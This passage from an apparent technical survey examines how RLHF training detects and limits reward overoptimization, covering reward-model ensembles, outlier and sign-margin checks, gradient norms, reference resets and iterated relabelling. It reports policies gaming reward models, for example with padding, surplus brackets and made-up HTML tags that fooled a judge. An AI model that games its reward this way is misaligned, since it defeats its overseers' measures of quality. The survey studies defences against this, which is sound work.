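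With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500 (about 8.4 nats of KL divergence), neither pessimistic rule led to overoptimization, but averaging the ensemble's rewards did when labels were noisy. The ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than a single reward model's with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. With PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a KL coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. So a run with an ensemble still needs a limit on how far the policy moves, though it seems the limit can be looser.

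Disagreement among the members of a reward model ensemble might warn that the reward has become inaccurate. When the policy trained on the mean score, the variance among members almost tripled during training with clean labels and grew about 2.5 times with noisy ones. The noisy ensemble also disagreed much more before training began, so a developer would have to compare the variance with its starting level rather than use one threshold for both cases. With the variance penalty, the variance grew only about 20%. The policy may have been avoiding responses with uncertain rewards, but training was also directly reducing the variance, so its small growth isn't independent evidence that the reward is still accurate.

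The third row of the table describes a real problem. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) reports several kinds of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent, because every member made similar errors. Ensembles generalised better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning seed, although both kinds beat a single reward model. The five members in Coste and colleagues' experiments shared one pretrained network, so they were the weaker kind. Pretraining several networks from scratch would take far more compute than fine-tuning copies of one.

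Even the less demanding kind of ensemble takes extra memory and computing time, because every member has to score every response. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives this as its reason for estimating uncertainty from a single reward model. Its method, AdvPO, uses the reward model's final-layer features, but it also needs the reward model's training data, which developers who download the model may not have.

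### Deriving the pessimistic rules

The ensemble rules began as heuristics. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives them from one assumption about the worst case. Let p be the distribution of plausible rewards for a response. An imagined adversary may replace p with a less favourable distribution q, at a price of c′ for every nat of KL between them. The lowest total of mean reward plus price is

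effective reward = −c′ · log( mean of exp(−r/c′) over p )

This is the KL-penalised objective with the sign reversed, so the adversary multiplies each reward's probability by exp(−r/c′), which favours low rewards.

As c′ becomes very large, the adversary's best choice is to change nothing, and the formula gives the ensemble's mean. As c′ goes to zero, it gives the lowest score. If p is normal, the formula reduces to the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2c′).

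The normal approximation can be badly wrong when one member's score is far from the others. For the scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 7, with c′ = 1, the exact formula gives 1.22, but the approximation's variance penalty gives −0.68. This is lower than any member's score, so the policy would avoid the answer more strongly than even the lowest score justifies. The paper still recommends the approximation for small ensembles, because a few scores give too little information about the rest of the distribution's shape. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71% for five members.

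Pessimism is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from uncertainty alone. The same paper shows that standard Bayesian averaging over the plausible rewards gives the mean *plus* the variance divided by 2β, which makes uncertain responses more attractive. The minus sign comes from choosing to guard against a worst case, which seems sensible when an optimiser is searching for overrated responses.

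The formula also depends on how accurate the spread is. Preference labels usually record only which response won, so a 51% preference and a 99% preference look identical in training, which makes the reward model's confidence less reliable. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test whether its suggested coefficient, 1/(2β), works better than tuning λ.

### Outliers in the reward model's internal representation

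A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, or a point in a space, before it computes a score. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found that overrated responses land in unusual places in that space if the reward model has an *information bottleneck*. A training run can then detect these responses without comparing several models. The paper's reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a random vector and computes the reward from that vector alone. Training favors vectors that predict preferences and penalizes any other information they carry about the response, so irrelevant features tend to drop out.

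Their indicator, the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP), takes four steps:

1. Pass responses from the supervised model and from the current policy through the bottleneck.
2. Compute the mean m and the covariance matrix S of the supervised model's vectors.
3. For each policy response, with vector v, compute D² = (v − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (v − m).
4. Work out how often a normal distribution would produce a D² at least this large, and report the share of responses for which the answer is below 1%.

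D is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which scales each deviation by the usual variation in that direction. For example, if two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a shift of 0.5 in the first gives D² = 0.25, and a larger value would occur by chance 88% of the time. The same shift in the second gives D² = 25, and a larger value would occur by chance about four times in a million. Ordinary distance is the same for both shifts, and in a test on one model and dataset it failed to separate hacked responses from normal ones.

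Miao and colleagues tested the indicator on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. MOP stayed low early in reinforcement learning, then rose sharply as outliers appeared. Across fifteen datasets, the outliers matched responses that GPT-4 had identified as hacked using a list of known symptoms, such as excessive caution, wandering off the question and repetition. This is good evidence that the indicator finds familiar kinds of hacking, but it can't show how the indicator handles errors that GPT-4 would miss.

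The researchers also subtracted a multiple of D from the reward during training. They compared this outlier penalty with a KL penalty, using InfoRM as the reward model for both and GPT-4 as the judge. With Llama2-7B, the outlier penalty won 57.0% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts and lost 13.0%, with the rest tied. Its advantage was much smaller on harmlessness prompts, where it won 30.0% and lost 24.2%.

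The bottleneck probably accounts for part of InfoRM's success, because it improves the scores as well as exposing outliers. Compared with a standard reward model, InfoRM was about equally accurate on data like its training set and 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points more accurate on four unfamiliar benchmarks. But without a penalty, InfoRM did not always do better than a standard reward model with a KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves. On harmlessness prompts with Qwen2.5-7B, policies trained with InfoRM alone won 29.7% of comparisons against that baseline and lost 37.8%. With the outlier penalty added, they won 33.9% and lost 27.1%.

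MOP requires training a new reward model with a bottleneck, because outliers did not reliably indicate hacking in a standard reward model. It also relies on the same assumption as the KL penalty, that responses similar to the supervised model's are safe, though it measures similarity by features that matter to preferences. MOP would therefore miss an overrated response with ordinary features, and it could wrongly flag a valuable new kind of answer.

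Other methods look for specific patterns rather than anything unusual. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) first trains a policy to find responses that a frozen reward model overrates, and an auditor to recognise those responses from the reward model's internal representations. During RLHF, the auditor then lowers the reward of responses it flags. The auditor presumably works best against exploits similar to those the first policy found.

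*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal state into many features that are mostly inactive, to find features that make a reward model's preferences unstable. Monitoring these features during RLHF is still a proposal. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) examines the policy's internal states instead. In one case where the reward model had learned to overrate apologies, these states differed clearly between eight overoptimized responses and eight normal ones. The demonstration is small, but it suggests that the policy's internal states may contain a usable signal of overoptimization.

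### How small an error would reverse an update?

A training run can also detect fragile judgements with a single reward model. In GRPO, a response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all the responses sampled for the same prompt. If the advantage has the wrong sign, the update pushes the policy in the wrong direction. SignCert-PO, the method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates how much the reward model would have to change for the sign to flip.

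The final layer of a reward model usually computes r = w · h + b, where h holds the response's features and w their weights. If h̄ is the average of the features over the group, the advantage is

A = w · (h − h̄)

Changing w by a vector of length ε can change A by at most ε times the length of h − h̄. The smallest change that could flip the sign is therefore

sign margin = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/margin, which gives the least favourable value the advantage could have if w is wrong by up to ε. The paper calls the margin the certified sign-preservation radius, which is unrelated to the radius of a trust region.

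For example, suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5. The first response's features are at a distance of 2 from the group's average, so its margin is 0.25. The second's are at a distance of 10, so its margin is 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the first keeps 60% of its advantage. The second's advantage is multiplied by −1, so training makes that response less likely even though the reward model scored it above average.

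The code sets ε separately for each batch so that a chosen fraction of responses (40% in one test) gets a negative multiplier. The method can therefore pick out the most fragile judgements in a batch, but it rejects the same fraction even when the reward model as a whole gets worse. To detect this decline from the margin, a developer would have to track the margin's typical size over the run.

The margin accounts only for errors in the final layer, but it also predicted how often a sign survived other disturbances. The rank correlation was 0.72 when the researchers disturbed all the reward model's parameters and 0.67 when they disturbed its inputs. Responses with larger margins also more often had the same sign under the gold model. During ordinary training, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50%, which is chance. With SignCert-PO it stayed around 60%,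 which is still low.

The table shows how often a gold model preferred each policy's answers to reference answers, in three of the paper's six settings.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% |
| GRPO variant without a check | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% |
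| Dai and colleagues' method | 40.4% | 78.3% | 31.3% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 36.0% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% |

SignCert-PO performed best in five of the six settings. In the middle column it did no better than GRPO without a check, and the gains were small with 3-billion-parameter models. It helped most when the reward model was trained on relatively few comparisons.

The ensemble results are surprisingly bad, given what Coste and colleagues reported. These ensembles had three members, each smaller than the single reward model, so that the total size was similar. But larger members did not help in the Pythia summarisation test, so size can't fully explain the poor results. An ensemble that works well in one setup may fail in another.

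The comparison with KL penalties used the Pythia summarisation task. At β = 0.001, gold reward collapsed both with and without SignCert-PO, so the method still needs a distance limit. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO gave a higher gold reward and win rate than the same KL penalty alone. With the 0.01 penalty alone, gold reward peaked at a KL of about 100 nats and then fell. Even the peak was below SignCert-PO's final level, so stopping early would not have closed the gap. However, the sweep ended at 0.01, and a single reward model needed 0.2 in the experiments by Coste and colleagues. The setups differ too much to assume the same value applies here, but testing larger penalties would make the comparison fairer.

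SignCert-PO adds negligible computation. An average training step took 7.47 seconds with it, 7.54 without it and 10.93 with AdvPO. The method's main weakness is that a large margin shows only that a judgement is stable. If the reward model learned from its training data to strongly favour padding, a padded answer can have a large margin and the wrong sign.

### Does the gradient reveal errors?

The *gradient norm* is the length of the vector that describes how expected proxy reward changes with each of the policy's parameters. Training computes this vector anyway, so tracking its length costs almost nothing. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that a large norm can be a sign of an inaccurate reward. The argument has three steps:

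1. Penalising the gradient norm steers training towards flat optima, where small changes in the parameters barely alter the proxy reward.
2. At a flat optimum, the policy rarely produces two very similar responses with very different proxy rewards.
3. If similar responses always have similar *true* rewards, every such pair is a mistake by the reward model. Fewer of these pairs means one less source of error.

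The third step comes with a formula. Suppose a fraction P of response pairs are very similar but have proxy rewards more than g apart, while the true rewards of responses that similar never differ by more than t. If g is larger than t, the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

2P · (σ(g) − σ(t))²

For g = 3, t = 0.5 and P = 10%, that is 0.022. The second step has been proved only for policies that choose continuous actions, such as the force a robot applies. Text has no obvious measure of distance between responses, and changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. The argument is therefore a reason to look for a link in language models, but the experiments have to establish it.

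The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write summaries, periodically resetting the reference policy. At intervals they had a gold model label new responses from the current policy, then computed the reward model's loss on them. They measured sharpness by disturbing the policy's parameters in 32 random ways and recording the largest drop in reward. After each reset, the gradient norm jumped while the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, sharpness and the reward model's loss all fell. All three followed the same cycle, so some of the correlation between them may reflect the time since the last reset.

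A second experiment used school arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K dataset. A small language model, given the correct solution, scored each answer from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the policy learned to earn high scores by adding surplus brackets and made-up HTML tags. Its scores rose sharply while its actual accuracy collapsed. The gradient norm rose as this reward hacking began, so it could serve as a warning.

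To penalise the gradient norm, the training code computes the gradient a second time at slightly shifted parameters and uses the difference to steer away from steep regions. In one experiment, this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but the whole step took only about 1% longer because generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K test questions when the reward came from either an exact rule or the judge.

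| Training | 0.5B, exact rule | 1.5B, exact rule | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When trained with the judge and no penalty, the larger model ended up far worse than before training. Adding the gradient penalty brought it within about five points of the result from the exact rule without a penalty. The effect is large, but each result for the larger model seems to come from a single run. The penalty also helped somewhat when the exact rule was used, so part of its benefit may come from steadier training.

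The gains were smaller in RLHF with a learned reward model. On general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter policy beat reference answers 59.2% of the time with the gradient penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so the test doesn't show whether people would agree. The gradient penalty's advantage over the KL penalty was larger when the reward model was less accurate.

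The researchers warn that a reward can also have flat optima that are wrong, in which case the penalty could cause reward hacking and a low gradient norm would be misleading. They did not see this in their experiments, but the example of the South African president shows how it can happen. The simplest possible policy has one adjustable parameter for each of the three answers. Its gradient norm is 0.37 under the reference policy, 0.44 at the optimum for β = 1 and 0.07 at the optimum for β = 0.25. The norm is lowest for the last policy, which has gone too far, because its answers vary so little that the gradient is small whether or not the favoured answer is good. The check might also miss a steady preference for longer answers, because each extra sentence would raise the score only slightly.

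### How the checks compare

All these signals come from models that took part in training, so an error in the preference data can affect both the reward and the check. A test from outside the training loop avoids this. *EvalStop* (2026) stops a run when its scores on separate downstream evaluations suggest reward hacking. In a simulation with both hacked and healthy runs, 98% of the runs it flagged were hacked, and it flagged 1.5% of the healthy ones. The 98% figure depends on how common hacking is. If only one run in twenty were hacked and the detector caught three-quarters of those, about 28% of its alarms would be false. *EvalStop* has not yet been tested on real training runs, and it can detect only the kinds of decline that its evaluations measure. Fresh preference labels would test the reward more directly but would cost more.

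| Check | Cost | Best evidence | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among reward models | Several reward models to train and run | Variance rose 2.5 to 3 times during training on the mean score; pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization, but did badly in a later comparison | Errors that all members share |
| Outliers behind an information bottleneck | A specially trained reward model | Sharp rise during training on four language models, matching responses that GPT-4 marked as hacked | Overrated responses with ordinary features |
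| Sign margin | Almost none | Predicted which signs would survive disturbances; best win rate in five of six settings | Stable errors, and errors in the size of an advantage |
| Gradient norm | Almost none to track; about 1% more time per step to penalise | Moved with the reward model's loss; 67.8% accuracy with a judge, against 55.5% for a KL penalty | Flat but wrong optima, and policies with little variety left |
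| Downstream evaluations | Repeated evaluation during the run | 98% precision in simulation | Any decline the evaluations don't measure |

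## Does moving the reference or retraining the reward model restore trust?

Moving the reference policy lets a language model change further, but making the scores more accurate requires changing the reward model. After every step it accepts, a trust-region method recentres the region on the new point and builds a new model of the objective there. In RLHF, updating the reward model takes much more effort than moving the reference, because people have to provide new preference labels, while copying a policy takes seconds.

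The example of the South African president shows the effect of moving the reference without retraining the reward model. Suppose we train at β = 1 until the policy reaches the exact optimum, make that policy the new reference (a *reference reset*), and repeat both steps with the same reward model.

| Rounds | KL from latest reference | KL from original reference | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
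|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.06 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 1.69 | 1.85 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 2.02 | 1.94 | 0.43 |

The fourth policy is the same as the one a single round at β = 0.25 produces. The KL from the latest reference shrinks every round, so a developer who watched only that number would think the policy was converging while the true reward was falling.

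### Moving the reference in direct preference training

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) introduced Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO), which adds a moving reference to DPO, in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. They tried one update rule that blends a share of the policy's parameters into the reference after every training step, and another that copies the whole policy into the reference at regular intervals. The labels never change, and neither rule checks whether the policy has improved, so TR-DPO moves the centre of its trust region without anything like an acceptance ratio.

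Gorbatovski and colleagues move the reference because of the shape of DPO's loss. Let m be how much more the policy favours the preferred response over the rejected one than the reference does, in log-probability. The loss for that pair is −log σ(βm), and its gradient is proportional to σ(−βm). This factor falls from 0.5 at βm = 0 to 0.018 at βm = 4, where the loss is nearly flat. DPO often lowers the probability of *both* responses, which shifts probability to text outside the dataset, and Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that a flat loss makes this hard to reverse. Resetting the reference to the current policy returns m to zero and the factor to 0.5.

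In a toy problem, ordinary DPO did move probability to sequences outside the dataset, and both update rules reduced this. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO, IPO and KTO, which learns from single examples labelled good or bad rather than from pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Method | Fixed reference | Blended at every step | Copied every 32 steps |
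|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% |

The gains for DPO and IPO are large, though the fixed-reference figures come from an earlier paper whose set-up the researchers reproduced. Results were more mixed on the Pythia models, which have 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each method with its fixed-reference version on dialogue and summarisation. Periodic copying won more often than it lost in 15 of 18 comparisons, but blending did so in only 10 of 18.

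The right update rate also varied widely. With Llama 3, the blend put 80% of the weight on the current policy. With the same weight, a 2.8-billion-parameter summariser lost 75% of its comparisons with plain DPO. It lost 60% with a copy every 64 steps and did best with a copy every 512 steps. A developer who uses a moving reference therefore has to tune the update rate as well as β.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also varied β and had GPT-4 score the responses for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. At small KL from the original model, policies trained with fixed and moving references scored about equally well. At larger KL, those trained with moving references scored higher, and no value of β gave the fixed reference as high a peak score. They conclude that lowering β is not enough. They left testing a β that changes during training to future work.

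### Resets with a frozen reward model

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested resetting the reference during online training, where the policy writes new responses and a frozen reward model scores them. An 8-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preference labels and scored the final summaries against reference summaries. Resets usually happened every 200 steps. The researchers tuned β separately with and without resets, and the best values were several times higher with them.

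| Model | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

With GRPO, resets helped three of the four models a lot but did not help the strongest one. With DPO, they made almost no difference. The researchers speculate that DPO gains little because it has no separate reward model, and therefore no sharp reward peaks for a policy to exploit.

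The benefit also did not carry over to general instructions. On AlpacaFarm prompts, resets reached a win rate of 17.4% with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, against 16.9% for a tuned penalty with a fixed reference. The rates were 27.1% against 27.6% at 1.5 billion parameters and 49.2% against 52.8% at 3 billion. The researchers ran the whole 1.5-billion-parameter pipeline three times, with a new reward model each time. Resets beat the fixed reference only in the run with the most accurate reward model, by 42.4% to 38.5%. This is consistent with resets merely letting the policy move further, which helps only when the reward is still accurate, but three runs are too few to be sure.

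### Why a lower β did worse

In theory, resets should be no better than a lower β. Each round multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β), so after k rounds

π_k(y) = π₀(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β) / Z

which is the optimum for a KL coefficient of β/k and the original reference. The objectives match as well as the optima. If every earlier round reached its exact optimum, then substituting the formula for π_{k−1} into the objective of round k gives

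expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_{k−1}) = k · [expected reward − (β/k) · KL(π ‖ π₀)] + constant

Multiplying an objective by k and adding a constant doesn't change which policy is best, or the direction of the gradient.

In experiments on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, resetting the reference was not equivalent to lowering β. If it were, a run with resets at β = 0.3 should match a run at β = 0.06 after five rounds. The two did reach a similar proxy reward at around that time, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. No fixed β matched the resets. The researchers then kept the original reference and lowered the coefficient to β/i in round i, so that both methods had the same ideal policy in every round. This schedule did better than a fixed β but still worse than the resets.

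Since the objectives are identical when each round converges, the difference has to come from rounds that did not reach the ideal policy, or from noise in training. The researchers favor the first explanation. After a reset, the penalty holds the policy near the one that training actually reached, where they think the reward model is relatively accurate. A lower β loosens the tie to the original reference without holding the policy near any other point. They link the reward model's accuracy there to the fall in the gradient norm late in each round, the warning sign from the previous section. Consistent with this, longer rounds gave more gold reward for the same KL, but rounds of 400 steps took too much computing time to be practical.

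The path a policy takes matters as well as where it ends up, at least for one small model. But moving the reference does not improve the reward model. If the reward model's errors favour padding everywhere the policy might go, resetting the reference to the current policy only removes the penalty for the padding it has already learned.

### Correcting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues move the reference and correct the reward model together, without collecting any labels. Because the original fit favours the responses in the dataset, they refit the model periodically, with each comparison weighted by how much likelier its two responses have become:

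weight = [π(preferred) · π(rejected)] / [π₀(preferred) · π₀(rejected)]

Here π₀ is the model that wrote the responses. The method requires that model's probabilities, so it can't use comparisons of human-written text or of answers from an unknown model.

With unlimited data, these weights recover the reward model that best fits the current policy's responses. With limited data, the effective number of comparisons falls quickly as the policy moves away from π₀. By a standard approximation, M reweighted comparisons are worth about M/(1 + χ²)² ordinary ones, where χ² is the divergence of the current policy from π₀ and the factor is squared because each comparison has two responses. For the long responses considered earlier, 1 + χ² is about exp(2K), so the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released would be worth about 22 at K = 2 nats.

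Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. A pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely still keeps a weight of about 0.9, so the corrected dataset is close to the original. The improvement is surprisingly large for such a small change. Averaged over three runs, the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter summariser rose from 62.9% with PPO to 73.6% with two corrections. Larger summarisers improved too, but the gains on chatbot prompts were only about three points.

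An ablation suggests that much of the benefit comes from the reference.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, with the value network and optimiser restarted | 60.0% |
| PPO, with a moving reference and the original reward model | 67.5% |
| Moving reference and one reward-model correction | 68.6% |
| Moving reference and two corrections | 71.7% |

Moving the reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points. The corrected reward appears to account for the other 4.2, but each row is a single run, and results for this model varied by two or three points between runs. Lowering β in ordinary PPO again failed to match the full method, even though the researchers had tuned β only for PPO.

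### Can unlabelled responses replace labels?

A training run constantly produces new responses, and using them without labels would be cheaper than asking people to label them. Domain adaptation aims to do this. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) trains a reward model on labelled text from one source and unlabelled text from another. A second output, the critic, learns to tell the two sources apart from the network's internal features. The network learns features that still predict preferences but don't let the critic distinguish the sources.

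They justify this with a bound. The error on the unlabelled source is at most the error on the labelled source plus half the steepest slope of the reward times the Wasserstein distance between the two sources. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the points of one dataset must move to turn it into the other. Training reduces the error on the labelled source and the distance between the two sources' features at the same time.

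How well it works depends on how different the two sources are:

- From English questions to Korean, Thai and Chinese ones, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1%.
- With ten labelled examples and a large unlabelled set of the same kind, it rose from 84.5% to 92.0%.
- From short fragments of argument to full student essays, the rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.508 to 0.556. A reward model trained on labelled essays reached 0.855.

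Wu and Choudhury did not try the method on a policy that drifts during training. This would be easy to do, using the original comparisons as the labelled source and the current policy's responses as the unlabelled one. But the method discards features that distinguish the two. That would help if the policy had learned to pad its responses, because the reward model would ignore the padding, but if the policy had also become more accurate, the reward model would ignore accuracy too.

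Another option is to let the reward model label the new responses itself. R2M, the method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, does this at every training step, after the policy update. Its reward model takes the policy's final-layer internal states as input along with the text. R2M treats the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as a preferred and a rejected response, and uses these pairs to update the scoring layer and the part that processes the internal states. An extra loss term pushes the scores of responses to the same prompt further apart. Most of the reward model stays frozen, which keeps the added computation small.

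With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, R2M raised GRPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 29.5% to 35.6%. With a smaller model on summarisation, it raised the win rate from 75.2% to 81.0%. Reading the internal states seems essential. Updating only the scoring layer on its own labels still improved the dialogue result, to 32.0%, but lowered the summarisation result to 67.0%. In a related test, replacing the internal states with random noise left the dialogue result below that of training without R2M.

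The updated reward model also agreed with the labels on 77% to 79% of pairs in a held-out preference dataset, up from 72% for the original model. This improvement isn't circular, since the labels didn't come from the reward model. But the dataset contains no responses from the trained policy, so the test doesn't measure the reward model's accuracy on them.

Self-labelling can reinforce the reward model's mistakes. At the β = 0.25 optimum in the South African example, the new pair would have the padded answer as the preferred response, and the update would strengthen the mistake. A similar problem may explain why an earlier method that retrains the reward model on synthetic labels did worse than plain PPO in three of the four settings where Ackermann and colleagues tested it, although they had to reimplement it themselves.

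### Collecting new comparisons in every round

The full remedy is to have people compare the policy's current responses, retrain the reward model on their judgments and continue training the policy. Anthropic used this method, called *iterated RLHF*, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports a controlled study with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, the gold model labelled the pairs, and a new 70-million-parameter reward model learned from them. A 410-million-parameter policy then trained against that reward model for 6,000 PPO steps. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so the policies moved hundreds of nats. Nearly every variant had eight runs.

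Retraining the reward model helped. Past about 200 nats, first-round policies had negative gold rewards, while fourth-round policies still had positive ones under every way of combining the data. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed each round but never closed, and most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. In each round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores diverged again once the policy had moved far enough, so a new reward model is also trustworthy only over a limited range.

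The study compared three choices about what to carry over between rounds.

Retraining the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the latest 1,000 comparisons, or 1,000 sampled from all rounds, worked less well but still far better than the first round. New labels therefore help even when the dataset doesn't grow. However, the first round may have been an unusually weak baseline, because reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance in experiments by Gao and colleagues.

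Averaging the scores or parameters of all the reward models trained so far brought no clear gain over using only the latest one. With larger, 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score performed almost as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was the most reliable choice, and continuing from the latest policy was the worst. After the continued policies overoptimized again in the second round, their mean gold reward never rose above zero, even with new reward models. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety, since a policy that always gives much the same answer gives reinforcement learning few alternatives to choose between. Starting from a blend of the latest policy and its own starting point gave steady improvement, but it did not fix the runs that had gone furthest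 wrong.

The last result doesn't necessarily count against trust-region methods, which always continue from the latest point. Those methods stay where they are after a failed step, whereas Wolf and colleagues' policies moved on after every round, good or bad. Restarting from the supervised model is a crude substitute for rejecting a bad step, because it also discards the progress made in good rounds. Restarting probably also helps explain why pooling works, since a policy that starts over passes through the regions that the earlier comparisons cover.

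The methods differ in what they move and in the labels they need.

| Method | Does the reference move? | What happens to the reward model? | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR-DPO | Yes | There is no separate one | The original comparisons |
| Reference resets | Yes | Nothing | The original comparisons |
| Reweighting | Yes | Periodic refit | The original comparisons, with each response's probability under the model that wrote it |
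| Domain adaptation | Untested with a drifting policy | Training on both sources | The original comparisons, plus unlabelled responses |
| R2M | No | Partial update at every step | The original comparisons, then its own scores |
| Iterated RLHF | Only if the policy continues from an earlier round | New model in every round | New comparisons in every round |

### How much could more rounds gain?

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate what iterated RLHF could achieve. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with new labels and a new reward model each time. Each round covers d/k and gains (d/k) · (a − b log(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

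R(d) = d · (a − b log d + b log k)

The policy gains b · d · log k more than it would in a single round over the same distance. The difference comes entirely from the b term, so new rounds don't recover anything lost to random noise in the reward.

The formula assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add up, so that ten rounds of distance 1 take the policy a distance of 10 from its starting point. Distances add up this way only if every round pushes the policy in about the same direction. The assumption that a and b stay the same seems weaker, because as a policy improves, its responses probably differ less in quality, which leaves the next reward model less to select for.

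Taken literally, the formula predicts far too much improvement from repeated rounds. Its peak is at d* = k · exp(a/b − 1), with height b · d*, so k rounds multiply both by k. Here are the results for a = 1 and b = 0.3, the illustrative values used earlier.

| Rounds | Distance at the peak | KL at the peak, nats | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 20.6 | 425 | 6.2 |
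| 4 | 41.2 | 1,701 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 103 | 10,634 | 30.9 |

Gold reward is measured in standard deviations, so ten rounds would make the average response 31 standard deviations better than the original policy's, which no plausible amount of labelling would achieve.

The formula fails even at a fixed distance, because b · d · log k grows without limit as the rounds get shorter. At a distance of 10.3, it exceeds the √(2K) limit for normally distributed rewards once there are more than 41 rounds. The error comes from the single-round formula, whose slope is infinite at zero. With these values, the single-round formula exceeds the limit at distances below about 0.25, and splitting a distance of 10.3 into 42 rounds makes each round shorter than that. Gao and colleagues say that the result can hold only up to some number of rounds, and that the smallest distance at which their law applies is unknown.

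The flattening that Wolf and colleagues saw after three rounds isn't a decisive test of the formula. The formula also predicts shrinking gains at a fixed distance, in the proportions 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29 for the second, third and fourth rounds. Their best policies restarted from the supervised model each round, so they never covered the distance in the separate stretches that the formula requires.

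## Could a measured acceptance ratio set the radius in RLHF?

A measured acceptance ratio could set the radius in RLHF if each check covers enough training for people to see a difference. Each check would then take a few hundred to a few thousand human comparisons. No published RLHF method appears to run the whole loop with fresh human labels, so the version below is constructed from trust-region theory, and any claims about how it would behave on a real language model are predictions.

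### Defining the ratio for a language model

Suppose a block of updates has taken the policy from one checkpoint to another. The developer samples one response from each checkpoint for several hundred prompts kept out of training. The reward model scores both responses, and a person who can't see the scores picks the better one. Let W be the share of pairs in which people pick the newer checkpoint's response. Let Ŵ be the share that the reward model predicts, which is the average of σ(r_new − r_old) over the same pairs. Then

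ρ = log( W / (1 − W) ) / log( Ŵ / (1 − Ŵ) )

Taking the log-odds turns a win rate back into a gap between two Bradley–Terry scores, so the actual and predicted gains are in the same units. If the reward model predicts that the new checkpoint will win 60% of comparisons and people prefer it in 54%, the gaps are 0.41 and 0.16, and ρ is 0.40. If people prefer the older checkpoint, ρ is negative.

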